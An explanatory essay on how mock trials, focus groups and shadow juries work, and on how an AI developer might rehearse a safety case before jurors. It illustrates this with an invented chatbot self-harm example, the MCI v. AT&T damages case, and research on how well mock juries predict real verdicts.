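# Mock Trials as Rehearsals for AI Safety Evidence

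## What a mock trial is and what an AI developer would rehearse

A mock trial is a shortened, private presentation of both sides of a lawsuit, held before the real trial, to people who act as jurors and whose decision is not binding. Trial lawyers in the United States pay for mock trials because they have often spent months or years with a case and can no longer tell how it will sound to someone hearing it for the first time.

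Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar difficulty. A developer's own engineers may find its test results strong, but a jury will also judge them if someone sues over an injury, as will a regulator if the law gives it that role. A rehearsal could show the developer whether such people find its evidence persuasive. Whether the evidence establishes that the system is safe is a separate question, which lay mock jurors are poorly placed to answer.

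### A day with mock jurors

Consultants organising a mock trial start by recruiting people who could sit on the real jury. According to the trial consultant Lindsay Bouchard in Attorney at Law Magazine's *Legal Focus Groups v. Mock Trials*, participants come from the same jurisdiction as the case or a similar one and match its demographics as closely as possible. The consultants screen out anyone with specific knowledge of the parties or the dispute. The recruitment method also affects the result. Prosise (2015), in *Ten Key Questions*, preferred random telephone dialling to advertisements because people who answer advertisements differ from the rest of the population, and some know the routine too well to react as ordinary jurors would. Douglas Keene, a past president of the American Society of Trial Consultants (ASTC), warned in The Jury Expert's *Why focus groups?* (2013) that recruits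 from employment agencies tend to think badly of corporations, which would matter to any company rehearsing its defence. Keene's article, first published in 2007, put the pay for a full day at $150 to $300. ALFA International's *Jury Consultants*, a guide for trial lawyers, gives an average of about $250.

Participants should not learn which side is paying, because people who know tend to give the answers they think the sponsor wants. For the same reason, FindLaw's *Using Mock Trials Effectively* advises holding the session in a medium-priced hotel rather than the lawyers' offices. Keene goes further and has the moderator tell participants that both sides asked for the session, which he acknowledges may not be true. Under the ASTC's *Code of Professional Standards* (2025), a consultant who has deliberately misled participants should debrief them afterwards if harm seems likely.

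The jurors first fill in a questionnaire about their backgrounds and their attitudes to the issues in the case. Then lawyers present both sides. In a session of eight or nine hours, Keene limits presentations to three and a half hours to leave enough time for the jurors' reactions. Because a trial of several weeks has to fit into that time, the lawyers concentrate on one or two of the questions the real jury will have to answer. Witnesses usually appear in clips from their video depositions, the sworn testimony that lawyers take before trial. In Keene's experience, five to seven minutes is enough for jurors to get a sense of a witness's credibility.

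The opponent's side needs a strong advocate, and both Prosise and Keene suggest giving that role to the lawyer who knows the case best. Keene also tells lawyers to assume that the judge will rule against them on every dispute about evidence, and to leave out any document that would devastate the opponent to see whether their case survives without it.

After each stage, the jurors write down which way they lean and what they made of the evidence. ALFA International's list of witness qualities to rate includes truthfulness, likability, evasiveness and how easy the witness was to understand. Jurors do this alone and in silence, because a judge would forbid real jurors to discuss the case before the end.

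When the arguments are over, the moderator reads out simplified legal instructions and a short verdict form, and divides the jurors into panels with a similar balance of leanings and demographics. Each panel then deliberates while the lawyers watch from behind glass or on camera. A panel aims for a unanimous answer but settles for a majority if time runs out. Prosise recommends three or more panels of eight to twelve people who have all seen the same presentation, because with a single panel nobody can tell a real weakness in the case from the influence of a few unusual jurors. Finally, a consultant asks each panel how it reached its answers, and may test the jurors' reactions to evidence that the judge might exclude from the real trial.

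### Focus groups and shadow juries

Lawyers often use "focus group" loosely to mean a mock trial, but a focus group is usually smaller and less formal. About 4 to 12 people discuss parts of a case with a moderator, typically early on, before the lawyers have settled their strategy. The participants usually give no verdict. Bouchard describes a defence team that had useful surveillance footage of a plaintiff but feared jurors would resent the spying. Almost nobody in the focus group minded, so the team decided it could rely more heavily on the footage.

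Practitioners disagree about how much a moderator should intervene. Keene is sceptical of watching people deliberate, because one or two can dominate and a misunderstanding can derail the discussion before anyone corrects it. Prosise warns that a moderator can substantially influence what a group concludes, and would leave the jurors alone for a good while before asking them anything. Prosise's approach has some merit for technical evidence, because real juries deliberate without a moderator and a developer needs to know how lay people will explain its statistics to one another, including the mistakes they make.

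A shadow jury follows a real trial as it happens. Hsieh's *Shadow juries* describes how a consultant recruits about 30 candidates and, once the court has seated the actual jury, picks people who match its members in age, income, gender and race. The shadow jurors watch from the public seats and give their opinions every day, without knowing which side hired them. Alexandra Rudolph and Tara Trask, two consultants writing in The Jury Expert, advise using five or six people and interviewing them separately. They call shadow jurors "lay translators" for the trial team and warn against expecting them to predict the verdict.

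Hsieh's main example is a Pennsylvania trial over a birth injury, in which twelve shadow jurors worked for the plaintiffs without knowing it. The jurors focused on a piece of evidence that the lawyers had not considered their strongest, so the lawyers refocused their questions and made new graphics around it during the trial. By the time an AI developer is in court, its tests are long finished, and a shadow jury could only help its lawyers explain them better. A focus group or mock trial held early enough could still lead the engineers to run another test.

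### What lawyers learn from it, and what they do not

Lawyers most often hold a mock trial to find their themes, the few simple ideas around which jurors organise the facts. In *Making the Most of Your Mock Jury Exercise*, Lender, Hochstadt and colleagues (2024) argue that lawyers absorbed in the details of a case should not settle its themes alone. Their example is an antitrust suit in which their firm represented the wholesaler C&S, which small grocery stores cast as a Goliath. C&S tested that story with mock jurors, and at trial it won with a single economic theme, that the stores had many wholesalers to choose from. One win cannot show how much the mock jurors contributed.

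Lender and colleagues also suggest running a first round entirely on paper, in an even tone, with the worst documents included and no advocate to soften them. Live argument and video testimony come in a second round. This format would suit a developer whose evidence is mostly documents.

Mock trials can also test exhibits. Molo and Margolis (2024), in *Taking an Important Case to Trial*, show draft graphics to mock jurors and revise them based on the jurors' comments. The jurors may also raise objections the trial team had not foreseen, or want evidence the team had not thought to offer. Molo and Margolis consider it a mistake to dwell on who "won" the exercise.

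Practitioners are cautious about using mock trials to predict outcomes, and their caution deserves some weight because they earn their living from this work. Keene points out that rulings on evidence, witness performance and jury make-up vary in ways that no rehearsal can reproduce. He does expect the values and sore points that move the jurors to carry over to the real trial. The ASTC tells its members to inform clients of the limits of such research in forecasting outcomes.

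Prosise calls damages, the sum of money that a jury awards, "arguably the least predictive element" of mock jury research. ALFA International is more hopeful, saying that an effective mock trial should reveal a range of damages and the factors that raise or lower the figure. The Pennsylvania case gives some support to Prosise's view. The real jury there spent 15 hours on damages and awarded $78.5 million, while the shadow jurors, who had sat through the same trial, took only an hour or two to reach a larger sum. The plaintiffs' lawyer suspected that they felt they were playing with Monopoly money. This is a single case, but mock jurors also award money that nobody will have to pay, and they hear far less of the evidence than the shadow jurors did.

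### The safety case

An AI developer would rehearse a safety case instead of a client's story. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope, meaning the conditions under which the case holds. The developer bears the burden of proof because the system is assumed to be unsafe at the start.

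In an invented example, a company wants to offer a chatbot to the general public, and some users will talk to it about harming themselves.

- **Claim:** the chatbot handles conversations about self-harm safely enough for adults to use it as a general assistant.
- **Evidence:** the company ran 1,000 test conversations about self-harm, and reviewers judged that the chatbot handled 995 of them correctly.
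- **Argument:** the test conversations resemble those that real users will have, the reviewers judged them rightly, the company tested the same system that it will release, and a failure rate of 5 in 1,000 is tolerable.

A safety case needs an argument for why the evidence supports the claim, though it is tempting to present only the claim and the evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as a rule that connects what we know to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI safety cases in which a claim about cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. In the chatbot example, every part of the argument is open to attack.

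The resemblance between test and real conversations is probably the weakest part. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran a mental-health chatbot called Ash through published test sets and examined 20,000 of its conversations with real users. On the tests concerning suicide and self-injury, Ash's responses counted as failures in 0.4 to 11.27 percent of cases, depending on the test. In the real conversations, the researchers found three mentions of self-injury risk, or 0.015 percent of the total, that did not set off a crisis response. Several of the researchers work for Ash's maker. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because most of the 20,000 conversations had nothing to do with self-harm, and three is a lower bound, since clinicians read only a selection of them. Even so, the study gives little reason to assume that a failure rate on invented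 prompts will match the rate among real users, which could be higher or lower.

The Ash study also bears on whether a company has tested the system it releases. The researchers ran the test sets on the conversational model alone, but a separate program that watches for signs of risk also protected real users. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs its evaluations of conversations about suicide and self-harm without the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives in the finished product, to see the model's underlying tendencies. In 2026 Anthropic reported some regressions in a new model's responses on these subjects and said it had largely dealt with them by changing the system prompt. Both choices are defensible, but an opposing lawyer would still ask which system was tested to get the 995.

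What counts as responding "correctly" is also a matter of judgment. Anthropic concedes that users' intentions are often ambiguous and that the appropriate response is "not always clear-cut", so another group of reviewers might have counted 980 or 999 responses as correct.

The last part of the argument is that 5 failures in 1,000 are tolerable. If the test conversations were a random sample of real ones, the true failure rate would plausibly lie between about 0.2 and 1.2 percent. At 0.5 percent, a service that has a million such conversations a year would mishandle 5,000 of them. Feakins and colleagues use a definition of risk that combines the probability of harm with its severity, so whether that rate is acceptable depends on what happens to the people in those conversations, which the test did not measure.

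A mock jury might never examine any of this. Its members might hear 99.5 percent as an excellent mark and accept the claim, or think only of the five and reject it. Either way, the developer would have learned about its audience but not about the chatbot. Engineers in older industries use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely justifies a decision already made, and rehearsing until the jurors agree could produce one. Expert criticism is the usual remedy. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues set out a procedure for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which a "red team" attacks the safety case before any decision-maker sees it. They also admit that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for the most capable AI systems, so for now a developer would be rehearsing an argument with gaps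 in it.

The people who might have to evaluate that argument include outside reviewers, the company's own board, regulators, judges and juries. A jury decides how a particular person was injured and whether the company is legally responsible, while a regulator decides whether the risk to all future users is tolerable.

The 995 successes count differently in a trial and in a regulator's decision on a release. Suppose a user came to harm after a conversation like one of the five failures. The family's lawyer would show the jury that conversation, and the 995 successes could help the company only indirectly, as a sign that it had taken reasonable care. The five failures might hurt it, as proof that it knew of the fault. The regulator has no conversation that led to harm to examine. Lee and colleagues observe that much discussion of AI safety takes place before any harm has occurred, so people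 infer its severity rather than observe it. The regulator has to rely on the failure rate and on the company's argument that the rate will hold once the public uses the system.

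## MCI v. AT&T: three mock juries before a $1.8 billion judgment

In June 1980 a federal jury in Chicago awarded the telephone company MCI $600 million against its much larger rival AT&T, and the judge tripled the sum to $1.8 billion, as antitrust law requires. MCI's lawyers had rehearsed the case before three mock juries. In 1983 an appeals court upheld most of the jury's findings against AT&T but threw out the whole award because of a gap in MCI's evidence about its losses. In 1985 a second jury awarded MCI $37.7 million before tripling.

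### How MCI came to sue

Until 1969 the US government treated telephone service as a lawful monopoly, and AT&T ran the long-distance part of it. That year the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the industry's regulator, let MCI offer "private lines" between Chicago and St. Louis. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, a business could use such a line to link its offices in the two cities by phone for a fixed monthly price. MCI's radio towers carried the calls between the cities, but MCI needed AT&T's local wires to reach each customer's office.

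The two companies soon disagreed about which connections AT&T had to provide. According to the appeals court's opinion, *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (Cudahy, 1983), AT&T would connect simple lines between two fixed points but refused services that ran through its local switching machines. In December 1973 MCI obtained a court order for the connections. A higher court reversed the order on April 15, 1974, and the next day AT&T told its local companies to cut off MCI's customers with 24 hours' notice. A week later the FCC ordered AT&T to provide the connections.

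MCI also objected to two of AT&T's pricing schemes. Telpak gave bulk discounts to the largest customers. Hi-Lo lowered prices on busy routes, many of which MCI planned to serve, and raised them on quiet ones. AT&T announced Hi-Lo in February 1973, a month after MCI published its own plans and prices. Refusing a rival the connections it needs to operate may well break antitrust law, but charging low prices usually does not unless a company sells below cost to drive the rival out.

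MCI sued AT&T in March 1974, accusing it of 22 kinds of misconduct. According to Hagley's *Taking on AT&T*, a history of the dispute, the two sides then spent six years exchanging documents and testimony before the trial.

### Three nights with mock jurors

According to Time's *We, the Jury, Find the...*, MCI's trial lawyers, Robert Hanley and Chester Kamin, started by hiring a political polling firm to find out what potential jurors thought of each side's arguments. They used the answers to profile the juror they wanted: intelligent, self-made and competitive, a first- or second-generation American, and open to the idea that AT&T had been unfair to MCI.

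Hanley and Kamin then recruited some of the respondents into three mock juries. On each of three successive nights, they presented the core of their case to a different jury and watched through a one-way mirror as the jurors deliberated. The following day they reviewed the jurors' reactions and revised the presentation for the next jury.

Few lawyers tested their cases on mock juries at the time. An article in the New York Times Magazine (1982) described jury research as only a decade old and too expensive for most cases. Its first major use was in the defence of the Harrisburg Seven, a group of political defendants, in 1971 and 1972. By 1982 most buyers were law firms representing either corporate giants or small companies and individuals who thought they had a good case against a large company. MCI was in the second group.

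Prosise recommends showing the same presentation to several panels. Hanley and Kamin instead changed MCI's presentation after each session, which let them test a fix within a day. But if the third jury liked the case better than the first, they could not tell whether the changes or the jurors were responsible. Time did not report what the mock jurors decided, what the lawyers changed, or whether anyone argued AT&T's side.

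At one point MCI offered, for tactical reasons, to give up its right to a jury. If AT&T had agreed, there might have been no jury to rehearse for, but it declined.

The real trial ran from February to June 1980. AT&T had first predicted it would take about 18 months. Judge John Grady gave each side 26 days for its main case, and MCI finished in fifteen and a half. Grady then ruled for AT&T on seven of the 22 charges and left 15 to the jury. The jurors answered a separate question about each charge and found for MCI on ten. They sided with AT&T on Telpak. For damages, however, the verdict form let them enter a single sum covering everything, and they entered $600 million.

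Lawyers on both sides still praised the jury afterwards. Hanley told Time he believed the Holy Ghost descends on jurors when they deliberate. George Saunders, AT&T's chief trial counsel, called them "a darn good jury" and blamed the judge's instructions for the result.

### One figure for every loss

MCI had asked for about $900 million, based on a study written mainly by its former controller, Mr Uhl. He estimated what MCI would have earned if AT&T had not interfered, using revenue projections that MCI had made in 1971 and 1972, when it was raising money from investors, and MCI's actual costs. He then compared this hypothetical company with the real one, year by year over about two decades, and converted the shortfall to its present value, the single payment that the future losses were worth at the time. The result was $452 million. MCI's experts roughly doubled it so that MCI would still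 have the full amount after paying tax on the award.

In preparing the study, MCI assumed that all 22 kinds of conduct were illegal. Only seven of the charges remained after the appeal. Grady had removed seven, the jury had rejected five, and the appeals judges set aside three more, which concerned Hi-Lo's prices, AT&T's early announcement of Hi-Lo, and one type of connection.

To see why this mattered so much, suppose a bakery loses $90,000 after a rival blocks its delivery vans and also starts selling cheaper bread. Only the blockade is illegal, so the bakery can recover only the losses it caused. If the bakery's accountant has calculated only the total, the jury has to guess how much of it came from the blockade.

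For MCI, the cheaper bread was mainly Telpak, which made up more than half of the private-line market. In Uhl's study, MCI earned an average of 85 cents a month for each mile of each line, while a Telpak customer who used every line paid 35 to 50 cents. AT&T argued that, on the study's own figures, MCI's costs were between 63 and 74 cents, so MCI could not have matched Telpak's prices without losing money. Under cross-examination, Uhl conceded that the 85 cents depended on there being no Telpak. The jury had just found Telpak lawful, but the study included no method for lowering the total to account for it.

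MCI argued that the price comparison understated Telpak's price. Telpak customers also paid terminal charges, AT&T billed them for about 19 percent more miles than MCI would have, and on average they used only three quarters of their lines. MCI calculated that Telpak's true price, including these factors, was 93 cents. The appeals court did not accept the calculation, because the federal government alone accounted for more than half of Telpak's mileage and used at least 95 percent of its lines.

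The judges found other weaknesses in the 85-cent figure. It included revenue from Execunet, an ordinary long-distance service that MCI had no legal approval to sell before 1977. No witness explained where the figure had come from. Its two sources were a consultant who never testified and a business plan that MCI never put in evidence.

MCI argued that once it had proved an injury, the law did not require it to divide up its damages. Cudahy agreed in part. When the effects of several unlawful acts are hard to separate, a plaintiff need not show how much damage each one caused, because otherwise a defendant could profit from its own wrongdoing. But the plaintiff does have to separate the losses caused by unlawful acts from those caused by lawful competition, which lawyers call disaggregation. Without that separation, the defendant would pay triple damages for things it was allowed to do.

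The jurors may have tried a rough version of it themselves. They found for MCI on two thirds of the charges and awarded two thirds of the money it had asked for, though the match could be a coincidence. If it was deliberate, the jurors treated every charge as equally costly, which cannot be right if Telpak alone was apparently a major part of the injury, as Cudahy thought.

Judge Wood, one of the three appeals judges, dissented in part and remarked that even recognised experts constantly quarrel about some of the matters in the case. The table of contents of the Seventh Circuit's decision lists sections of the dissent on disaggregation and on the revenue assumption, so a different panel might have viewed Uhl's study more favourably. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 1983, according to the legal database Leagle, so MCI and AT&T got no further ruling on the study.

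### The second jury

The appeals court left AT&T's liability in place and ordered a new trial only on damages. It told MCI that any new study must account for Telpak, Hi-Lo and the other lawful conduct, and give a proper basis for its main assumptions.

MCI returned with a much larger claim. According to the Los Angeles Times' *MCI's Damage Award Only $37.7 Million in AT&T Antitrust Case*, MCI projected losses of $2.9 billion and doubled that to $5.8 billion to cover tax. AT&T conceded that it owed damages, but no more than $36.4 million and perhaps as little as $7.5 million. Grady, who presided again, told the jurors to name one sum for Execunet and another for the services MCI had been running when AT&T broke the law. They awarded nothing for Execunet and $37.7 million for the other services, which was tripled to $113.1 million.

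That was only slightly more than AT&T's highest figure, and it surprised many securities analysts, who had expected around $1 billion after tripling. US West, one of the regional telephone companies that shared the liability after AT&T's break-up, had already settled with MCI for an estimated $63 million, while the other six ended up owing about $12 million each.

Disaggregation explains only part of the fall from $600 million to $37.7 million. The second jury also saw a different study and heard AT&T argue that only actual losses should count, not projected ones. It awarded nothing for Execunet, which suggests that it largely accepted that argument.

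MCI still got lasting value from the first trial. The seven surviving findings established that AT&T had broken the law, and Hagley credits MCI's case with giving the Department of Justice a blueprint for its own suit, which ended in the break-up of AT&T.

### Who could have found the flaw

Time does not report whether the mock jurors heard the damages study. If they did, they had little reason to object to its single total, since the real jurors reached an award with it. Grady also let the award stand when AT&T asked for a new trial. The failure to separate the damages undid the award only on appeal, when the judges asked whether the evidence had given the jury a reasoned way to arrive at a sum.

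An antitrust specialist who read the study before the trial might well have asked the same thing. In 1975 another federal appeals court had ordered a new trial for a car dealer whose experts had projected its sales without allowing for lawful competition. In 1978 a California judge ruled against the computer company Memorex in its suit against IBM, partly because nobody could adjust its damages claim if one of IBM's acts turned out to be lawful. Neither decision was binding in Chicago, but Cudahy relied on both. He also noted that MCI could perhaps have cured the defect with evidence on how to adjust the award if AT&T's prices were not predatory, which might have been a fairly modest addition. Judges can now consult the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which includes a section on disaggregating damages when a plaintiff challenges several acts.

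A safety case can have much the same weakness. The invented chatbot company had 995 successes in 1,000 test conversations, a failure rate of 0.5 percent. A regulator might decide that 200 of those conversations were nothing like what real users write, and ask for the failure rate on the other 800. That rate could be anywhere from zero, if all five failures were among the excluded 200, to about 0.6 percent, if none were. The company can answer only if it has kept separate results for each type of conversation. Mock jurors may never ask for that breakdown, but a statistician probably would.

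The rehearsal's effect on the real verdict is also hard to judge. Hanley and Kamin had strong facts, including AT&T's order to cut off customers at a day's notice, and they had survey results to guide their choice of real jurors. They tried the case to the real jury only once, so nobody knows how MCI would have done without the mock juries. Only comparisons across many cases can show whether mock juries generally match real ones.

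Lawyers can credit a rehearsal for a win even when the rehearsal went badly. In *Mock Trials*, Garvey and Hnat (2002) mention a suit against K-Mart in which the plaintiff did poorly before three of four mock juries and then won a record award. They think the mock juries were key to that award. They may be right, but if a win can be credited to the rehearsal whether it went well or badly, we learn very little about rehearsing from the win.

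Judges and juries usually reach the same verdict in civil cases, so MCI's case shouldn't be taken as a sign that they generally see evidence differently. Vidmar (1989), in *Empirical Research and the Issue of Jury Competence*, describes a University of Chicago project, begun in the 1950s, that covered more than 6,000 civil verdicts. Judges and juries agreed in 78 percent of the cases, and juries awarded about 20 percent more than the judge would have. In MCI's case, the appeals judges upheld seven of the jury's ten findings against AT&T. On damages, the jurors had to name a sum, while the judges had to decide whether the evidence was good enough to support one. Lawyers who want to prepare for that kind of scrutiny can rehearse before retired judges instead of mock jurors.

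## How closely mock juries match real ones

In a study published in 1974, Oxford researchers had mock juries sit through 30 real criminal trials. The mock jury and the real jury disagreed in a quarter of them. Few other studies have compared mock and real juries in the same case. Academic researchers mostly compare one kind of mock juror with another, and the consultants who say their mock trials predict real verdicts choose which cases to publish. Lawyers therefore have little reason to treat a mock verdict as a forecast, but a few dozen mock jurors are enough to bring out most of the common objections to a case.

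### What mock jurors miss

Psychologists use "external validity" to mean how far a simulation's results hold for real decision-makers. There are many reasons to doubt the external validity of jury experiments. The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* notes that the trial materials are usually fictional and much shorter than a real trial. Ross (2024), in *Mock Juries, Real Trials*, adds that most experiments include no deliberation. Often the participants never meet, and many only read a written summary and answer questions about it.

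The mock trials that lawyers pay for are more realistic. The jurors are adults from the right area, the dispute is real, and the panels deliberate. But the evidence still has to fit into a day or so, and nobody will go to prison or pay damages because of what the panel decides. Ross regards the lack of real consequences as a problem for every method except studying real juries at work, since people may think differently when their decision has serious effects.

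Mock jurors are also volunteers, even when a consultant matches the panel to the local population by age, income and race. According to Ross, the jury researcher Cheryl Thomas found that 87 percent of real jurors would rather not have been called.

### Students and other adults

Most academic research on external validity tests whether students make different decisions from other adults. Bornstein (1999), in *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations*, looked at the 113 jury simulations that the journal *Law and Human Behavior* published in its first 20 years. The jurors were students in 65 percent of them, a share that rose over the period. In 55 percent, the jurors read about the trial instead of watching or hearing it. Only two studies used live actors.

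Bornstein reviewed 26 studies that compared students with other adults. Only five found an overall difference in verdicts, and in most of those the students were more lenient towards criminal defendants or more generous to people suing for damages. Trial format also seemed to matter little. Of 11 studies that compared formats such as transcripts, audio and video, three found an effect on verdicts. The more realistic format led to more guilty verdicts in two of them and fewer in the third.

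Bornstein concluded that the lack of realism "may not matter much". The review counted how many studies found a statistically significant difference, which is crude because a small study can easily miss a difference that exists. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, is better at detecting small effects. In 2017 Bornstein and six colleagues published a meta-analysis of 53 studies comparing students with other adults. For criminal cases, it covered guilty verdicts, ratings of the defendant's culpability, and sentences. For civil cases, it covered liability verdicts, liability ratings, and damages. Students and other adults did not differ on guilty verdicts, culpability or damages. On sentences and liability, the differences were small or went in opposite directions.

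An average over many kinds of case can still hide a difference between students and community members in one of them. In *Reality check*, McCabe, Krauss and Lieberman (2010) gave 138 students and 240 mock jurors chosen to represent the community a mock hearing on whether to confine a sexually violent offender. The representative jurors were more punitive than the students and were persuaded more by clinical experts. In *With Theater, You Have to be Ready for Anything*, Ruva and Sykes (2022) varied whether an expert testified in an experiment with 674 people, and also found that whether participants were students or community members influenced their decisions. An AI developer's evidence would come largely from experts, so rehearsing it on students would be unwise.

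Some differences may appear only when people deliberate. In one experiment that Bornstein cites, student juries deadlocked less often than juries of local residents, although the two groups convicted equally often when they reached a verdict. An experiment that collected only individual verdicts would have missed the difference in deadlocks.

All these studies compare mock jurors with other mock jurors, so they cannot show whether either group behaves like a real jury. For example, if having nothing at stake made everyone more willing to convict, students and other adults might both convict 60 percent of the time in a case where real jurors would convict 50 percent of the time. A study comparing the two groups would find no difference, even though both convicted too often. Bornstein left the effects of deliberation and of real consequences out of the review, and said that both needed more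 research.

### Mock juries at real trials

Courts almost never let researchers observe real juries as they deliberate, which would be the obvious way to test how closely mock juries match them. British and Canadian law restricts research on jurors, and elsewhere judges and officials protect the privacy of deliberations. Ross names one exception, a research programme that gained access to civil jury deliberations in Arizona.

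Researchers can question jurors after a trial, but jurors forget, and they may give the answers they think they should give. Courtroom Sciences, a consultancy, says firms have checked their mock trials against such interviews for years. According to its *Bringing Objectivity Into Settlement Decisions* (2021), the comparisons showed how mock trials could fail and led consultants to change their methods.

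Surveys of real jurors and mock jury studies can give very different answers. Ross's main example is a UK dispute over "rape myths", false beliefs about such things as how a genuine victim would behave. Thomas's group at University College London surveyed real jurors after trials and reported that hardly any held such beliefs. A review that drew mainly on mock jury experiments found "overwhelming evidence" that jurors do. Of the 28 experiments it cited on whether these beliefs make people reluctant to convict, 25 found a link, but only two of the 28 included deliberation. The review also covered more realistic mock trials, with acted scenes and deliberation, in which jurors voiced the myths. Jurors also voiced them in another mock jury study, commissioned by the Scottish Government, although other jurors very often challenged them. The Scottish Government relied on the mock jury evidence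 when it proposed a pilot of judge-only rape trials.

Ross proposes sending mock juries to real trials. They would hear everything the real jury hears and then deliberate separately while researchers record them. To avoid relying on volunteers, the researchers could recruit people summoned for jury service but not used. They could also have several panels watch the same trial, and vary each panel's make-up or instructions to see what changed.

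The Oxford study worked much like this, with mock jurors chosen from the electoral roll. A few years later, researchers in Illinois placed two mock juries in the courtroom at each of 12 trials to find out whether the people lawyers exclude from juries would have reached different verdicts. Researchers in Korea have since run a similar study.

The mock and real juries disagreed in a quarter of the Oxford trials, and it is hard to say whether that is a lot. With only 30 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 43 percent. Two real juries would not always agree either, and since only one real jury hears each case, nobody knows how often they would differ. If they would also differ a quarter of the time, the mock juries did as well as anyone could expect. But juries can agree often without seeing the evidence the same way. Two juries that each convicted at random in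 80 percent of cases would agree 68 percent of the time.

The judges in the University of Chicago project agreed with civil juries in 78 percent of cases, so the Oxford mock juries were apparently no better than judges at matching real juries. The comparison is rough because the Oxford trials were criminal trials in another country.

Mock jurors who watch a real trial still know that their verdict has no effect. This may matter most for damages. In the Pennsylvania birth-injury case, the shadow jurors awarded more than the real jury did.

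### The consultants' case for prediction

The psychologist George Speckart, who has run more than 800 mock trials and focus groups, makes the strongest claims for their accuracy. In *Do Mock Trials Predict Actual Trial Outcomes?*, published by Courtroom Sciences, Speckart accepts that many mock trials predict nothing. Those that lawyers hold mainly for practice should not be expected to. But Speckart says a mock trial can predict both the verdict and the damages "to a substantial degree" if the mock jurors resemble the real jury pool, they see what the real jury will see, and the researchers analyse the results properly.

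Speckart reasonably argues that a mock trial can fit into a day or two, because jurors deliberate on the small part of the evidence they remember and the mock trial only needs to include that part. In a civil case the lawyers can largely identify it in advance, because the witnesses have already testified in depositions. Speckart doesn't claim this for criminal cases, which usually have no depositions. The most accurate of the firm's mock trials took several days, and much of the effort went into the witness testimony.

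Speckart also warns against averaging the sums that individual jurors name. Groups tend to award more than their members would on their own, so the right figure to use is the average across panels. The article gives seven examples of what it calls precise prediction:

| Case | Award by each mock panel | Published average | Real award |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI v. Burlington Northern, 1989 | $500m, $160m, $310m | $323m | $345m |
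| Newman v. Stringfellow, 1992 | $175,000, $300,000, $80,000 | $183,000 | $138,000 |
| Exxon Valdez, 1994 | $2bn, $3bn, $4bn, $12bn | $5.2bn | $5.0bn |
| AHDC v. Fresno, 2001 | $1,000, $1, $10,000 | $3,667 | $1 |
| Steele v. First Union, 2002 | $140m, $275m, $320m | $245m | $239m |
| Heavy equipment case, 2003 | $25m, $37m, $112m | $58m | $55m |
| Legal malpractice case, 2008 | $88m, $20m, $140m | $83m | $73m |

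Five of the seven averages were within 15 percent of the real award, but only five of the 22 individual panels came within 25 percent.

In the heavy equipment case, none of the three panels was close to $55 million. A fourth panel that agreed with the lowest would have lowered the average to about $50 million, and one that agreed with the highest would have raised it to about $72 million. In the Exxon Valdez case, the first three panels averaged $3 billion, and only the fourth panel's $12 billion brought the average near the real award. A real jury is also a single panel, so if real juries vary as much as these mock ones did, the heavy equipment jury needed some luck to land within $3 million of the average.

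Speckart's *Do virtual mock trials produce valid results?* describes what appears to be the same heavy equipment case, as a California product liability suit. In this account, the mock juries averaged $58 million and the real jury awarded "the same amount". The earlier account had a $3 million difference, which hardly matters, but this one reports an exact match.

The bigger problem is how the seven cases were chosen. Speckart expects sceptics to call them cherry-picked and admits that many other mock trials did not predict the outcome. He also mentions a longer list of cases in which both the mock and the real juries found for the defence, but does not print it. Most lawsuits settle, so the 800 mock trials and focus groups must have produced far fewer real verdicts, but without knowing how many, readers can't tell whether the matches reflect skill or luck. If an average had only a one-in-ten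 chance of landing within 15 percent of the real award, a firm with 50 such cases could expect five good matches.

Speckart also says that when a mock trial fails to predict the outcome, the usual reason is that the researchers were unqualified or the lawyers did not put in the work. This may often be true, but people who judge the quality of a mock trial only after they know the real verdict can explain away any failure. For a fair test, a firm would have to write down its forecast and its view of how well the mock trial had gone before each real trial, and then publish every result.

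Other practitioners claim less for mock juries. The Civil Jury Project's *We Hold These Jury Decision-Making Truths to be Self-Evident* states that small group research does not predict trial outcomes but is useful for showing patterns in how jurors decide. In *More Than a Feelin'*, Knutson, Gordon and Greene (2015) distinguish two kinds of mock trial. An exploratory mock trial, with 24 to 36 jurors, shows how people respond to the evidence but is "less than ideal" for predicting the outcome. A confirmatory mock trial uses 36 or more jurors over several sessions, simulates the trial more closely, and is meant to suggest the likely result. Knutson works for a litigation consultancy.

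### How well lawyers predict on their own

A mock trial can be useful without being very accurate, because it only has to be better than the forecasts lawyers would otherwise rely on, which are often poor.

Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers to name the minimum result they would accept in a real case and estimate their chances of getting it. The average estimate was 64 percent, and 57 percent of the lawyers achieved their minimum. The most confident lawyers were the furthest off. According to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*, those who put their chances at 86 to 100 percent succeeded only 70 percent of the time. Lawyers who gave themselves about a 27 percent chance on average succeeded in nearly half of their cases.

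Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were as overconfident as the rest. The researchers asked some lawyers to think of reasons they might fail before giving their estimate, but this did not reduce their overconfidence. The study is limited evidence about juries because only 31 percent of the cases went to trial and most of the others settled.

When the researchers contacted the lawyers again after their cases ended, 66 percent said they had achieved their minimum goal, but only 57 percent had achieved the one they originally stated. The lawyers had no obvious reason to mislead the researchers, so they had probably forgotten what they first said or come to see the result more favourably. Consultants who recall how often their mock trials were right could easily make the same mistake.

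Misjudging a case can be expensive. Knutson and colleagues describe a study of 2,054 California cases that went to trial or arbitration after settlement talks failed. Sixty-one percent of the plaintiffs got less than the defendant had offered, at an average cost of $43,100. Only 24 percent of the defendants would have done better to settle, but their mistakes cost an average of $1.14 million.

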